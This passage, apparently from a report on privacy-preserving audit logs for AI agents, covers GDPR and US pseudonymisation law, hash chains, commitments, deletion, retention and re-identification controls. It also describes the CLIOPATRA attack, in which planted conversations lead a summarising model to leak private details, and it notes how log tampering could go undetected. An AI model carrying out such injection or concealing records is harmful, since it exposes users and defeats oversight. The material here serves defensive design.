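Suppose the retailer's exported log contains an HMAC for each customer and employee, the amount, the time and the tool's name, but no personal names or free text. The retailer keeps the key. The table applies the EDPB's draft to each organisation that might have this log.

| Who has the log | Whose means of identification count | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
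| Retailer | The retailer's | Personal data |
| Hosting company | The retailer's | Personal data |
| Auditor who follows the retailer's instructions | The retailer's | Personal data |
| Auditor who decides independently what to do with the data | The auditor's | Depends on the remaining details |
| Regulator who can demand the key | The regulator's, including its legal powers | Personal data |

The retailer cannot make the log anonymous for itself by giving the key to one department and the log to another, because the company as a whole has both. Separating them still reduces the risk to customers and helps the retailer meet its security duties.

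The hosting company has no key and may have no interest in Brandt, but it stores the log for the retailer, so the EDPB judges the data from the retailer's perspective. Otherwise, a controller could avoid the law by outsourcing its work. The EDPB's example is an online retailer that sends excerpts of customer records to an agency for analysis. As a processor, the host needs a contract, must secure the log and must tell the retailer about any breach. If the host is elsewhere, the GDPR's rules on sending data outside the EU also apply, even when the log uses keyed hashes.

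If the host also analysed its customers' logs to improve its own product, it would be deciding on a separate purpose. The EDPB's approach suggests that whether the logs are personal data for that use depends on what the host itself could find out, and a company that hosts logs for many businesses may be able to compare them.

Whether the log is personal data for an auditor depends on the assignment. If the retailer specifies which refunds to check and how, the auditor is probably a processor and holds personal data. If the auditor decides for itself what to do with the data, its own ability to identify people counts, as it does for an independent research institute in another of the EDPB's examples. The boundary is uncertain. In the SRB case, the EDPS argued that it did not need to assess Deloitte's abilities fully, because Deloitte was not a controller and was bound to the SRB by contract.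 The CJEU decided the appeal without examining that argument.

An independent auditor still has to meet the two conditions the CJEU set for Deloitte. The auditor must not be able to get the key, query the pseudonym service or get names by asking the refunds desk. The remaining details must not identify anyone either. If the retailer rounded the times and amounts and used a new pseudonym for each execution, the extract might be anonymous for the auditor, but the auditor could run fewer checks on it.

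For a regulator that can legally demand the key, the log is personal data from the start, even if the regulator never uses that power. The EDPB states that a legal route to additional information is a means reasonably likely to be used. The regulator can review the pseudonymised log first and ask for identities only if it finds something wrong, but it has to protect the log as personal data throughout.

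If the auditor is reasonably likely to pass the extract to a regulator, the EDPB treats the data as personal for that transfer and, indirectly, for the auditor. Audits often exist to give regulators evidence, so relatively few auditors of agent logs may be able to claim that their data is anonymous. An auditor who reports only findings and totals, and never passes on the records, has a better case for that claim.

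The retailer does not need to list every such inquiry in its privacy notice, because a public authority that receives data for a particular inquiry is not legally a recipient. The authority must still follow data protection rules.

Most organisations will find it simpler to treat every extract as personal data. The retailer has to comply with the GDPR for its own copy anyway, and the law allows it to share personal data with an auditor if it has a legal basis. Proving that an extract is anonymous for one recipient requires a documented assessment that may be out of date a year later.

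### The proposal to change the definition

The EU may still change the definition of personal data, though this has become less likely. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposed definition, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* describes the change as an attempt to write the CJEU's recent rulings into law.

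The proposal differs from the CJEU's ruling in how it treats data passed to someone else. Under the Commission's text, information would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. So an auditor who could not identify Brandt would not hold personal data just because the extract might next go to a regulator who could. The Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for deciding when pseudonymised data are no longer personal for certain organisations.

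Supporters want a test that limits the GDPR to organisations that can actually identify people. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that data protection authorities have interpreted the GDPR into a "law of everything", and counts the new test among the Commission's four main reforms. Svenskt Näringsliv, which represents Swedish businesses, calls the retreat from these reforms a step in entirely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. A clearer test could make it easier to share logs for research or audits, because a recipient without the key would know in advance which duties applied.

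The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The civil-rights group EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the removal of the new definition and of the Commission's proposed powers. The objection is strongest when records pass along a chain of recipients. If each company could consider only its own ability to identify people, records about Brandt might pass through several without the GDPR's protection before reaching one that could identify Brandt.

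The member states have sided with the opponents. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that a leaked draft from February 2026 already left out the new definition. In comments the Council of the EU collected in *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France welcomed keeping the current definition as the CJEU interprets it. Poland also welcomed the deletion but was open to addressing the problem another way. In April, a Council note put a new Article 29a under the heading of pseudonymisation and reported that most delegations wanted the definition left unchanged.

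The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation standards, as White reports. The European Parliament had no position by 25 October, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, and negotiations cannot begin without one. Until the institutions agree on a change, a designer should use the existing definition and the CJEU's ruling, because a log that is anonymous only under the Commission's version may never count as anonymous in law.

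### Codes and hashes in US law

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so whether a log is legally personal data depends on the industry and the state. The strictest rule about codes applies to health data.

HIPAA, the federal law on health information, covers most healthcare providers and health insurers, and companies that handle patient data for them. It would cover a hospital's billing agent but not the retailer's refunds. HIPAA's privacy rule offers two ways to de-identify data. The hospital can remove 18 types of identifier, provided it does not know of any way to identify patients from what remains, or it can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

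The rule allows the hospital to add a code so that it can re-identify patients later. The code must not be derived from information about the patient, and it must not allow anyone else to identify the patient. The hospital may not use or disclose the code for any other purpose, or disclose how to re-identify patients with it. A random token such as C-41877 meets the first requirement, but an HMAC of a patient's e-mail address does not, even if the key is secure, because the address is information about the patient.

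Guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services allows a hospital to use keyed hashes if an expert approves them and the hospital does not disclose the keys to anyone, including the recipients of the data. The guidance treats a hash without a secret key as an identifying code.

Removing the 18 types of identifier would also make the log harder to review. The list includes every part of a date about a patient except the year, so an auditor could not see the day an agent opened a patient's file. An expert could allow more precise dates if the remaining risk of identifying a patient was very small.

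California's consumer privacy law covers many businesses that handle residents' data, and since 2023 its main rights have applied to employees as well as customers. Its definition of pseudonymisation closely follows the GDPR's. The law also lists a "unique pseudonym" among the identifiers that can be used to recognise a person over time, so replacing Brandt's address with a lasting code does not remove the log from the law's scope.

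In California, information is de-identified only if nobody can reasonably link it to a particular consumer. The business must also take reasonable measures to prevent anyone from linking it to a person, publicly commit not to re-identify it, and require recipients by contract to follow the same rules. A contract therefore has a larger formal role than it does under the EDPB's guidelines, though it is still not enough by itself.

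A retailer that keeps the audit log's key so that it can notify Brandt after a mistake can hardly make the public commitment not to re-identify people, because it intends to do so when necessary. The law makes an exception for testing whether de-identification works, which would permit trial attacks on the log but not notifying people of mistakes.

In July 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading business practices, published a post called *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*. They argued that a hash can still identify a person and that companies should not claim otherwise. The post was not a new rule, but it drew on cases the FTC had already brought. In one, the FTC accused BetterHelp, an online counselling service, of sending hashed e-mail addresses to Facebook while knowing that Facebook could match them to its users.

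A secret key unknown to Facebook would have prevented the matching. But the staff's argument also applies to identifiers that nobody can reverse, if companies can use them to track a person over time. A retailer that gives its customers keyed pseudonyms that last a year should therefore describe its log as pseudonymised, in the United States as well as in Europe.

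## Combining tamper-evident logs with retention limits and deletion

The retailer's own copy of the refund log is personal data, whatever codes it contains, so the GDPR limits how long the retailer may keep it and sometimes entitles Brandt to have records deleted. Both requirements are hard to reconcile with a tamper-evident log, which is designed to let reviewers detect later changes and deletions.

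### How a hash chain works

The usual method is a hash chain, in which each record contains the previous record's hash. Here are three refunds from 17 November, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:32, refund of €84.90 | none | 4c1e |
| 2 | 14:35, refund of €31.50 | 4c1e | b07a |
| 3 | 14:41, refund of €212.00 | b07a | 92df |

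The software computes each record's hash from its content and the previous record's hash. Suppose an employee changes the amount in record 2 to €13.50. Record 2's hash becomes e663, but record 3 still contains the original hash, b07a, so a program that recomputes the chain finds a mismatch. Deleting record 2 also causes a mismatch, because no remaining record has the hash b07a.

But the employee can also write e663 into record 3. The hash of record 3 then changes from 92df to 18b4, and because no fourth record stores the old hash, the change can't be detected from the log. Deleting record 3 leaves no sign either. In a longer log, the employee would have to recompute the hash stored in every later record, which a computer does quickly. A hash chain alone therefore doesn't protect against anyone who can rewrite the whole log, including the retailer.

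An anchor is a copy of a recent hash kept where the log's owner cannot change it. If the retailer e-mails 92df to its auditor that evening, the auditor will later notice that a chain ending in 18b4 is not the original. An anchor protects only records written before it, so with daily anchors someone could still rewrite the current day's refund records.

Even an anchored chain cannot show that the software failed to record an action. If the agent pays a customer through a tool that the logging software doesn't monitor, the chain has no gap. The retailer would need an independent source, such as the payment system's totals, to notice the missing record.

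### Designs for agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines a hash chain with public anchors. The recorder captures what the model proposed, which policy checks ran, who approved the action, what was executed and what changed, along with the sources, software versions and delegation behind it. This content goes into a separate store that can be encrypted. The chain contains only short records with a hash of the content, the time, the tool's name and a few other details.

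After every 100 records, the recorder hashes their hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash is left. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, an auditor needs only seven other hashes to confirm that a record belongs to the batch. The recorder combines the final hash with that of the previous batch and publishes the combined hash on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers copy and check. Publishing the combined hashes for 100,000 records would cost an estimated $2.30 on a network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

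To test the design, Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted records at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000. The chain alone exposed the change at nine positions and missed it at the last record. Adding the Merkle tree exposed all ten, because the altered record no longer matched the batch's stored hash. Neither method could detect a fork, in which the owner keeps two consistent histories and shows them to different people, but comparing the histories with the published anchors exposed every fork.

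The retailer probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the retailer and its auditor can agree on one in advance. A public blockchain is most useful in a dispute between organisations that have not agreed on an intermediary. Bindschaedler and colleagues also mention a framework for language-model audit trails that covers governance and training as well as deployment.

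*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for tamper-evident agent logs. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and this version expired on 29 September 2026. Each agent session has its own hash chain, and an operator can store the session's closing hash elsewhere as an anchor. The format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and uses their SHA-256 hashes instead.

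These hashes are computed without a secret or random value, so anyone can test guesses against them. In Sharif's example of a £500 payment, the hash of the payment's parameters begins d4735e3a265e16ee, as does the SHA-256 hash of the character "2". The example hash is obviously a placeholder, but short or predictable parameters in a real log would be just as easy to guess.

### Deleting a record from the chain

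Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, an organisation must delete or anonymise personal data once it no longer needs them for the purpose of the processing. Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, for example if the organisation no longer needs the data, or if the person objects to the processing and the organisation has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue.

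Routine expiry works fairly well with a hash chain if the retailer starts a new chain each month. The first December record contains the final November hash. When November's records expire, the retailer deletes the November chain except for its final hash, and the December chain still passes every check.

Erasing only Brandt's record is harder. Sharif proposes replacing it with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's identifier, its time and the previous record's hash, and adds when and why the operator deleted the rest. The next record still contains the original record's hash, so the tombstone stores that hash too, and the checking program uses it instead of the tombstone's own hash.

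Sharif writes that this removes all personal data from the record. That is doubtful, because anyone can test guesses at the missing fields against the stored hash. If the original record was digitally signed, the tombstone also keeps the signature, and anyone with the public key can test guesses against it too.

Tombstones can also conceal misconduct. The checking program accepts any text next to the right hash, so an employee who can edit the log could replace an incriminating record with a tombstone that cites the GDPR. Whatever deletion method it uses, the retailer should therefore add a new record to the chain for each deletion, with the deleted record's number, the reason and the approver's role. An auditor can then count the deletions and investigate if many of them involve one employee's refunds.

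### Putting only commitments in the chain

The retailer can avoid tombstones by keeping personal data out of the chain. A commitment is a value that fixes some content without revealing it. The retailer can compute one as

```
commitment = SHA-256(random value ‖ content)
```

and store the random value only with the content. As with payload digests, the random value prevents anyone from confirming a guess. The refund log would then have three layers:

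- The chain contains a record number, a commitment to the event record and the previous hash.
- The event record contains the time, agent version, pseudonyms, amount and result, together with a commitment to the payload.
- The payload contains the messages and tool results.

An auditor who receives an event record and its random value can recompute the commitment and compare it with the chain. The retailer can erase an event record or a payload by deleting both it and its random value, which leaves the chain intact.

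If the retailer deletes only Brandt's payload, a reviewer can still check who authorised the refund, whether the order belonged to Brandt and whether the agent waited for approval, but nobody can check whether Brandt reported damage. If the retailer also deletes the event record, the reviewer can see only that record 1 existed and that the neighbouring records are unchanged.

A SHA-256 commitment is safe because nobody can search all the possible random values. A perfectly hiding commitment would remain safe even against unlimited computing power. The Pedersen commitment is one example:

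```
C = g^m × h^r
```

Here m is a number that represents the content, r is a random number, and g and h are fixed public numbers. For example, let g be 2 and h be 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If m is 5, representing the fifth standard refund reason, and r is 4, then 2^5 × 3^4 = 2,592, which leaves 16. But the sixth reason with r = 8 also leaves 16. Each of the ten reasons leaves 16 for some value of r, so once the retailer has deleted m and r, no calculation can show which reason it was.

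However, someone who knows how g and h are related can cheat. In the example, 3^7 leaves a remainder of 2, so the retailer could work out the second value of r and claim that the refund had a different reason. Real systems use groups so large that nobody can find the relation with present methods, but an auditor still has to trust that the retailer didn't choose g and h already knowing it. Generating g and h by public rules can provide that assurance.

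### Destroying keys

Copies of a payload may remain in backups or on write-once storage after the retailer deletes the original. The retailer can make all the copies unreadable at once by encrypting each customer's payloads under a separate key and later destroying that key. A new 32-byte key for each of 50,000 customers every month adds up to only about 19 megabytes a year, so the retailer can store the keys in one place and keep few backups of them.

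Each key has to be generated at random rather than derived from another key. *Agent Flight Recorder* derives a key for each batch of records from a master key, then derives a key for each record from the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that deleting a record's key is useless while the batch key exists, because the recorder can compute the deleted key again. By the same reasoning, it can recompute a deleted batch key from the master key. The scheme is suitable for giving an auditor access to only three records out of a thousand, but it cannot permanently erase one customer's records without affecting others.

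The random value used in the payload's commitment also has to be stored inside the encrypted payload. If it is in the event record instead, someone can still test guesses about the content against the commitment after the retailer has destroyed the key.

Deleting one person's details is harder when a payload concerns several people. Brandt's message also mentions Mrs Lind, who has no key because she is not a customer. If she asks the retailer to delete her details, destroying Brandt's key would remove all of Brandt's November payloads. It would be better to decrypt the message, remove her name and address, and store a new version with a new commitment at the end of the chain.

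Destroying a payload key also leaves the pseudonym in the event record. If the pseudonym is an HMAC of Brandt's address under a key the retailer uses for all customers, the retailer can recompute it and cannot destroy the key for Brandt alone. If the pseudonym is a random token, the retailer can delete the lookup table row that links it to Brandt. Records with the same token can still be matched, so a reviewer can see repeat refunds, but the retailer can no longer use the token to notify Brandt. The date and amount of a refund may still identify Brandt to a bank, so deleting the row does not make the event records anonymous.

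### What the EDPB accepts

The EDPB's *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), final since 7 July, contain its most detailed advice on what may remain after a deletion. Some parts do not cover chains that a single organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB suggests that the protective measures could be useful for any blockchain with personal data. A retailer's hash chain raises the same problem of what may remain after a deletion, on a smaller scale.

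| What stays in the chain | The EDPB's assessment |
|---|---|
| Encrypted data after the key's destruction | Unreadable unless the key had leaked or someone later breaks the encryption |
| Plain hash | Generally too weak for personal data on a public blockchain |
| Salted or keyed hash after deletion of the salt or key | Should not be linkable to the original, if the function is unbroken and the secret never leaked |
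| Perfectly hiding commitment after deletion of the content and random value | Useless for recovering or recognising the data |

The EDPB treats personal data as personal data even after it has been encrypted or turned into a salted or keyed hash. It advises against putting either form in a blockchain because erasing it is then often difficult, although elsewhere in its guidelines it prefers keyed hashes to readable data if something has to go there. It gives its firmest assurance about perfectly hiding commitments. SHA-256 commitments are not perfectly hiding, so a retailer that uses them should document why nobody could guess the random values.

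Bitkom (2025), an association of German technology companies, asked the EDPB to confirm that destroying decryption keys satisfies the right to erasure. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) did not accept requests to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. The final text is also more cautious than the plain-language summary of the draft, in which the EDPB (2025) wrote that the proof left on the chain can't identify anyone once the data stored outside it are deleted.

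The retailer should therefore both destroy the key and delete the encrypted payload. Deletion may not be feasible on a public blockchain, because strangers have copies, but the retailer controls its own storage. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR.

### When the retailer may refuse erasure

Article 17(3) lets an organisation keep data that it needs for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public tasks, public health, archiving, research, or legal claims. The exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims matter most for an agent's log.

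The obligation must come from EU or national law, so the retailer cannot create one by signing a contract with an auditor. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could be such an obligation if the system is high-risk. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), EU rules on crypto-assets and money laundering require certain businesses to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after the business relationship ends. The retailer may have to keep the amount and date of a refund for tax purposes, but it can record these in its accounts without keeping Brandt's message.

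If Brandt disputes the refund, or the retailer is investigating Moreau for fraud, the retailer can keep the relevant records until the case ends. The exception covers only the records a claim requires, so the mere possibility that one of 50,000 customers will sue would not justify keeping all their messages.

Keeping Brandt's remark about the hospital needs extra justification because the remark is health data. Article 9 prohibits using such data unless a specific exception applies. There is an exception for legal claims, but not for a company's general interest in keeping good logs.

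### Security and fraud as reasons to keep a log

For most of the log, the retailer will probably rely on legitimate interests, one of the GDPR's six legal bases. The EDPB's final *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) list fraud prevention and information security among the purposes for which an organisation may consider this basis. The GDPR's preamble also recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, as far as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate.

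A security purpose does not settle the matter, because the EDPB requires an organisation to meet three conditions and document its assessment beforehand:

- The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real at present. "Detecting refunds that employees send to friends" is specific enough to assess, whereas "possible future use" is not.
- The organisation must need the data. If year-long employee pseudonyms and comparison facts would reveal these refunds just as well, the retailer cannot justify storing customers' names in the log.
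- People's interests and rights must not outweigh the organisation's interest. The assessment includes the effect on them, what they could reasonably expect and any additional safeguards. Restricted access and early deletion of messages would help the retailer here.

The National Law Review reported that, under the EDPB's 2024 draft, controllers should specify the type of fraud they want to prevent and the data they need to prevent it. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, finds that the final version softens the EDPB's position but is still ambiguous in places. A company that based its assessment on the draft should check that assessment against the final text.

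Even if the retailer meets all three conditions, Brandt can object under Article 21. The retailer then has to stop using the data unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh Brandt's interests or needs the data for legal claims. An active fraud investigation might qualify as compelling grounds, but wanting complete statistics is unlikely to, since the retailer can count the refund before deleting the record of it.

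### A retention schedule

Sharif recommends keeping an agent's log for at least 12 months if the system is high-risk and at least six months otherwise. A single period is too crude for the retailer, because Brandt's message reveals more than the event record and is useful for fewer reviews. The retailer could use the following periods, counted from the end of the month of the refund. The law does not prescribe them, and the retailer would have to justify each one.

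| Data | Period | Purpose | What reviewers lose afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payloads and their keys | 3 months | Complaints and checks of how the agent read a message | Any check of the content |
| Event records and token table | 12 months | Checking single refunds, finding repeat refunds, notifying customers | All checks of single refunds |
| Chain entries | 12 months | Showing that event records are unaltered | Proof of the month's order and integrity |
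| Monthly counts by agent version and result | 5 years | Comparing versions of the agent | Long-term trends |

Under this schedule, the retailer would delete Brandt's payload at the end of February 2027, and the event record and chain entry at the end of November 2027. It has to keep a token's table row until the customer's newest event record expires. It should leave pseudonyms out of the counts and merge small groups, such as a night shift with only one employee.

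A three-month retention period would be too short for an incident discovered as late as Anthropic's January break-in. The retailer can limit the loss of information by recording comparison facts and the types of data the agent shared before it deletes each payload. If it expects errors in a new version of the agent to take longer to be found, it can also keep that version's payloads longer, provided it sets a new end date.

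Brandt may ask for erasure before these periods end. If no exception applies, the retailer destroys Brandt's payload keys, deletes the payloads, event records and table row, and records the deletions in the chain. Restoring a backup can bring the deleted data back, so backups need an expiry date too. After restoring one, the retailer has to use the record numbers in the chain to repeat every deletion made since that backup before anyone can search the restored log.

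## Controlling who may re-identify a person in the log

Someone at the retailer can turn a pseudonym back into a name until the retailer destroys the key or table row that links them. A few reviews need the name, so the retailer has to decide who may ask for it, who may refuse, and who checks the requests afterwards.

### From a suspicious pseudonym to a name

Suppose a reviewer notices that employee E-118 requested nine refunds for customer C-30562 in one month. The retailer could handle the case in five steps:

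1. The reviewer files a request that lists the records, the suspected misconduct and what someone will do with the name.
2. The key holder answers a narrower question first, such as whether C-30562 is a business account. A business that regularly returns faulty stock might explain all nine refunds, and the case would end there.
3. Someone outside the reviewer's department, for example a company lawyer, checks that the evidence justifies the request and that pseudonyms cannot settle the matter.
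4. The key holder looks up E-118 and nobody else, and gives the name to the person who will interview the employee. The reviewer doesn't need it.
5. The software writes the request, the reason and the decision to the tamper-evident log, without the name.

The reviewer holds the log, and a separate key holder holds the key that links pseudonyms to people. The key holder should see the pseudonym and the approval but not the accusation. The reviewer should not have access to the shift rota or the customer database, because they could match log entries against those records to re-identify people without asking the key holder (a linkage attack).

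The number of narrower questions also needs a limit, because each yes-or-no answer can halve the group of people who fit. Nine well-chosen questions can single out one of 400 employees, and 16 can single out one of 50,000 customers.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) recommends similar limits for anyone who investigates agents. It distinguishes how detailed the records are (totals, de-identified records or identifiable ones) from how many a party may see (all of them, the results of approved searches, or specific records on request). Investigators would get identifiable records only after showing a compelling need, obtaining a third party's approval, or both. Some regulators need broader access, such as the US derivatives regulator, which collects large traders' identities so that it can add up their positions across several brokers.

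### Splitting a key between three parties

The five steps still depend on the key holder to refuse unapproved requests. With secret sharing, the retailer splits a key into shares so that no single party can use it. The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is 7. The software picks a random slope, here 5, computes 7 + 5x for each of three parties, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

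| Party | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal department | 1 | 12 |
| Works council, which represents the staff | 2 | 17 |
| Outside auditor | 3 | 22 |

The software then deletes the key and the slope. If the legal department and the auditor agree to a request, they can combine their shares to work out that the line rises by 10 over two steps, or 5 per step. Going back one step from 12 gives the key, 7. The legal department alone knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. For every possible key from 0 to 22, exactly one slope fits that share, so the department can't learn anything about the key from it. The method is the same for a real 256-bit key, which is a number of up to 78 digits.

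The retailer can't lock its HMAC key away like this, because the logging software needs that key for every new record. It can instead store each customer number next to the pseudonym, encrypted with a public key and fresh randomness, and split only the matching private key. If it also uses a new random HMAC key each month and destroys the old one, two of the three parties must cooperate to recover a name from an earlier month. During the current month, anyone who obtains the HMAC key can still test names against the log.

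Once two parties have rebuilt the private key, whoever has it can decrypt every record. Threshold decryption prevents this because nobody ever assembles the key. Each party applies its share of the key to the one encrypted customer number that needs to be revealed, and combining the two results reveals only that number.

### Two agencies in China's agent-identity system

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a national system that divides knowledge between institutions instead of dividing a key. This method, which the paper calls split-knowledge binding, lets a company check that a verified person is behind an agent without learning who that person is.

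| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's identity and a reference number | Which agents the person runs |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents registered under it | Who the person is |
| China Internet Network Information Center | Each agent's address and public key | Anything about its owner |
| Company the agent deals with | The agent's address and a record of each verified call | The owner's identity and reference number |

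To register an agent, a person first proves their identity to the ministry in a process that includes a facial check. The ministry sends the State Information Center a reference number and confirmation that the person is real. It gives every other service a different number for the same person, so services cannot use the numbers to match their records. The person then registers the agent's public key with the Center, which issues a digital credential. The facial check happens once, but each new agent normally needs its own registration. For businesses, the national register of organisations takes the ministry's place.

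When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it uses the credential to create a fresh proof. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of it. If the agent later turns out to have defrauded the service, a legal authority can find its owner in three steps:

1. The service's record shows which agent made the call.
2. The authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number for that agent.
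3. The authority orders the ministry to say whose number it is.

Only the legal authority ever has both the name and the agent the case concerns, because the Center does not learn the name and the ministry does not learn which agent is involved. A thief or a curious employee at one agency gets only one of the two, whereas a single database would give them both.

He and colleagues assume that the ministry identifies people correctly, that the two agencies never combine their data outside the legal process, and that the legal authority follows the law and does not pass names to companies. No software enforces the last two assumptions. Each agency may log its own step, but at present no oversight body can combine the two logs to check a complete trace, because that body would then hold both halves. The system does not tell people when an authority has identified them.

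The paper predates the platform's public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and contains no measurements. Insiders wrote it. The first author runs a company that helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it, and the others work for Chinese state bodies involved in the system.

### When one authority can compel everyone

The two agencies belong to the same state, and an authority that can compel both faces no technical barrier to identifying a person. He and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese authorities can lawfully do this. The split makes identification slower and leaves records at two agencies, but the design would not prevent mass identification if the law allowed it. An authority might also start by tracing people for serious crimes and gradually extend this to minor offences.

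He and colleagues consider such a system defensible only if companies are a greater threat to the agent's owner than the state is, and if courts effectively restrain the authority. They advise "do not deploy escrow here" where courts do not. The paper shows how such a system can work, but He and colleagues decline to judge whether China meets these conditions, which leaves open whether people there should trust it.

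The design has other weaknesses. A fraudster can pay someone else to register, and the trace then leads to that person. The State Information Center can link all of one person's agents into a profile, and a single order would be enough to attach a name to it. The center can also block all of those agents at once, and the paper does not settle which agencies may request a block or how the owner could appeal.

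A threshold scheme would resist abuse better, as He et al. concede, because an authority without enough shares could not identify anyone. But institutions across the country would have to manage and replace the shares, and a legitimate investigation would stall if too few institutions responded. The state would probably also appoint everyone who held a share.

The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the legal, security and audit departments hold the three shares, a director they all report to can order any two to cooperate. In a two-of-three scheme, at most one share should go to someone the director can instruct. A court could still compel all three parties.

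### Should platforms and counterparties see who is behind an agent?

Many people who work on agent identity would reject the Chinese design for hiding too much. He and colleagues report that companies selling agent-identity products commonly treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. South wants agents to prove on whose behalf they act. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running instance an identifier, with information available to anyone who might deal with that instance. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that consumers are unlikely to trust agents with important tasks without such visibility.

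The main reason for visible identities is that someone harmed by an agent needs a person to hold responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares this to identity checks on ride-sharing drivers, which reassure passengers who would otherwise stay away. In the Chinese system, a defrauded shop can't find the agent's owner on its own and depends on the authorities to act. A platform can't ban the owner either, because the owner can return with a new agent that has no visible link to the old one. He and colleagues accept both drawbacks of the design.

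Chan and colleagues warn that if people use agents for much of what they do, information about the agents amounts to information about the people. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because the company that runs them sees everything that goes in and out. The company or a government could abuse that access. Some users run agents on rented computers instead. Requiring the owners of those computers to monitor these users would make matters worse, because a handful of providers dominate the market and would end up monitoring much of society. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that losing anonymity can endanger people and deter whistleblowers.

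The disagreement narrows because someone can link an agent to a person without publishing the link, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out. A trusted intermediary could keep the person's identity and release it when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

Suppose Brandt's own shopping agent asks the retailer for the refund. The retailer needs proof that the agent acts for the customer who placed order 88213, which Brandt's customer account can provide. But if the agent used one identifier at every shop, the shops could combine their records of it. The Chinese system has this problem because an agent's address is the same everywhere. An agent that always buys for the same household could reveal its owner's identity without any legal order.

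### Reviewing summaries of many records

Some reviews don't need to single out anyone. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without employees reading the conversations:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few accounts or conversations.
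3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

Clio assigned 94% of about 20,000 artificial conversations to the right category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so running it on the retailer's 50,000 monthly refunds might cost about $25.

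Clio also revealed a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines, a pattern invisible in any single conversation. Anthropic banned the accounts. Summaries can therefore help reviewers find a problem, but acting on it may still require someone to identify the accounts involved. At the retailer, summaries could show that the agent often misreads complaints about crushed boxes, but not whether it opened the right order for Brandt.

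Summaries can leak as well. Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it presented a pilot that lets outside researchers use it. Anthropic reported that testers it had brought in could not identify any users. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) consider that test too narrow because it did not cover attackers who add their own conversations to influence the summaries. In their experiments on a local copy of the system with artificial medical conversations, an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract their illness in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong. The share fell when the system analysed more conversations.

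Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that this will be enough without a formal guarantee. The retailer should take the attack seriously, because any customer can send its refund agent text that a summarising model will later read.

*Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with differential privacy throughout, so its privacy guarantee does not depend on a model following instructions. But as with noisy totals, a reviewer could miss fraud that involves only a few people.

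### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An outside reviewer also depends on the organisation for access and permission to publish. Two AI companies negotiated terms for both in late 2026. Their agreements cover the risks of AI models and protect company secrets more than customers' privacy, but a retailer that invites an auditor also has to settle access and publication.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

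METR had less freedom in an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. The terms let Anthropic block publication or redact anything, though it redacted nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data and could redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text.

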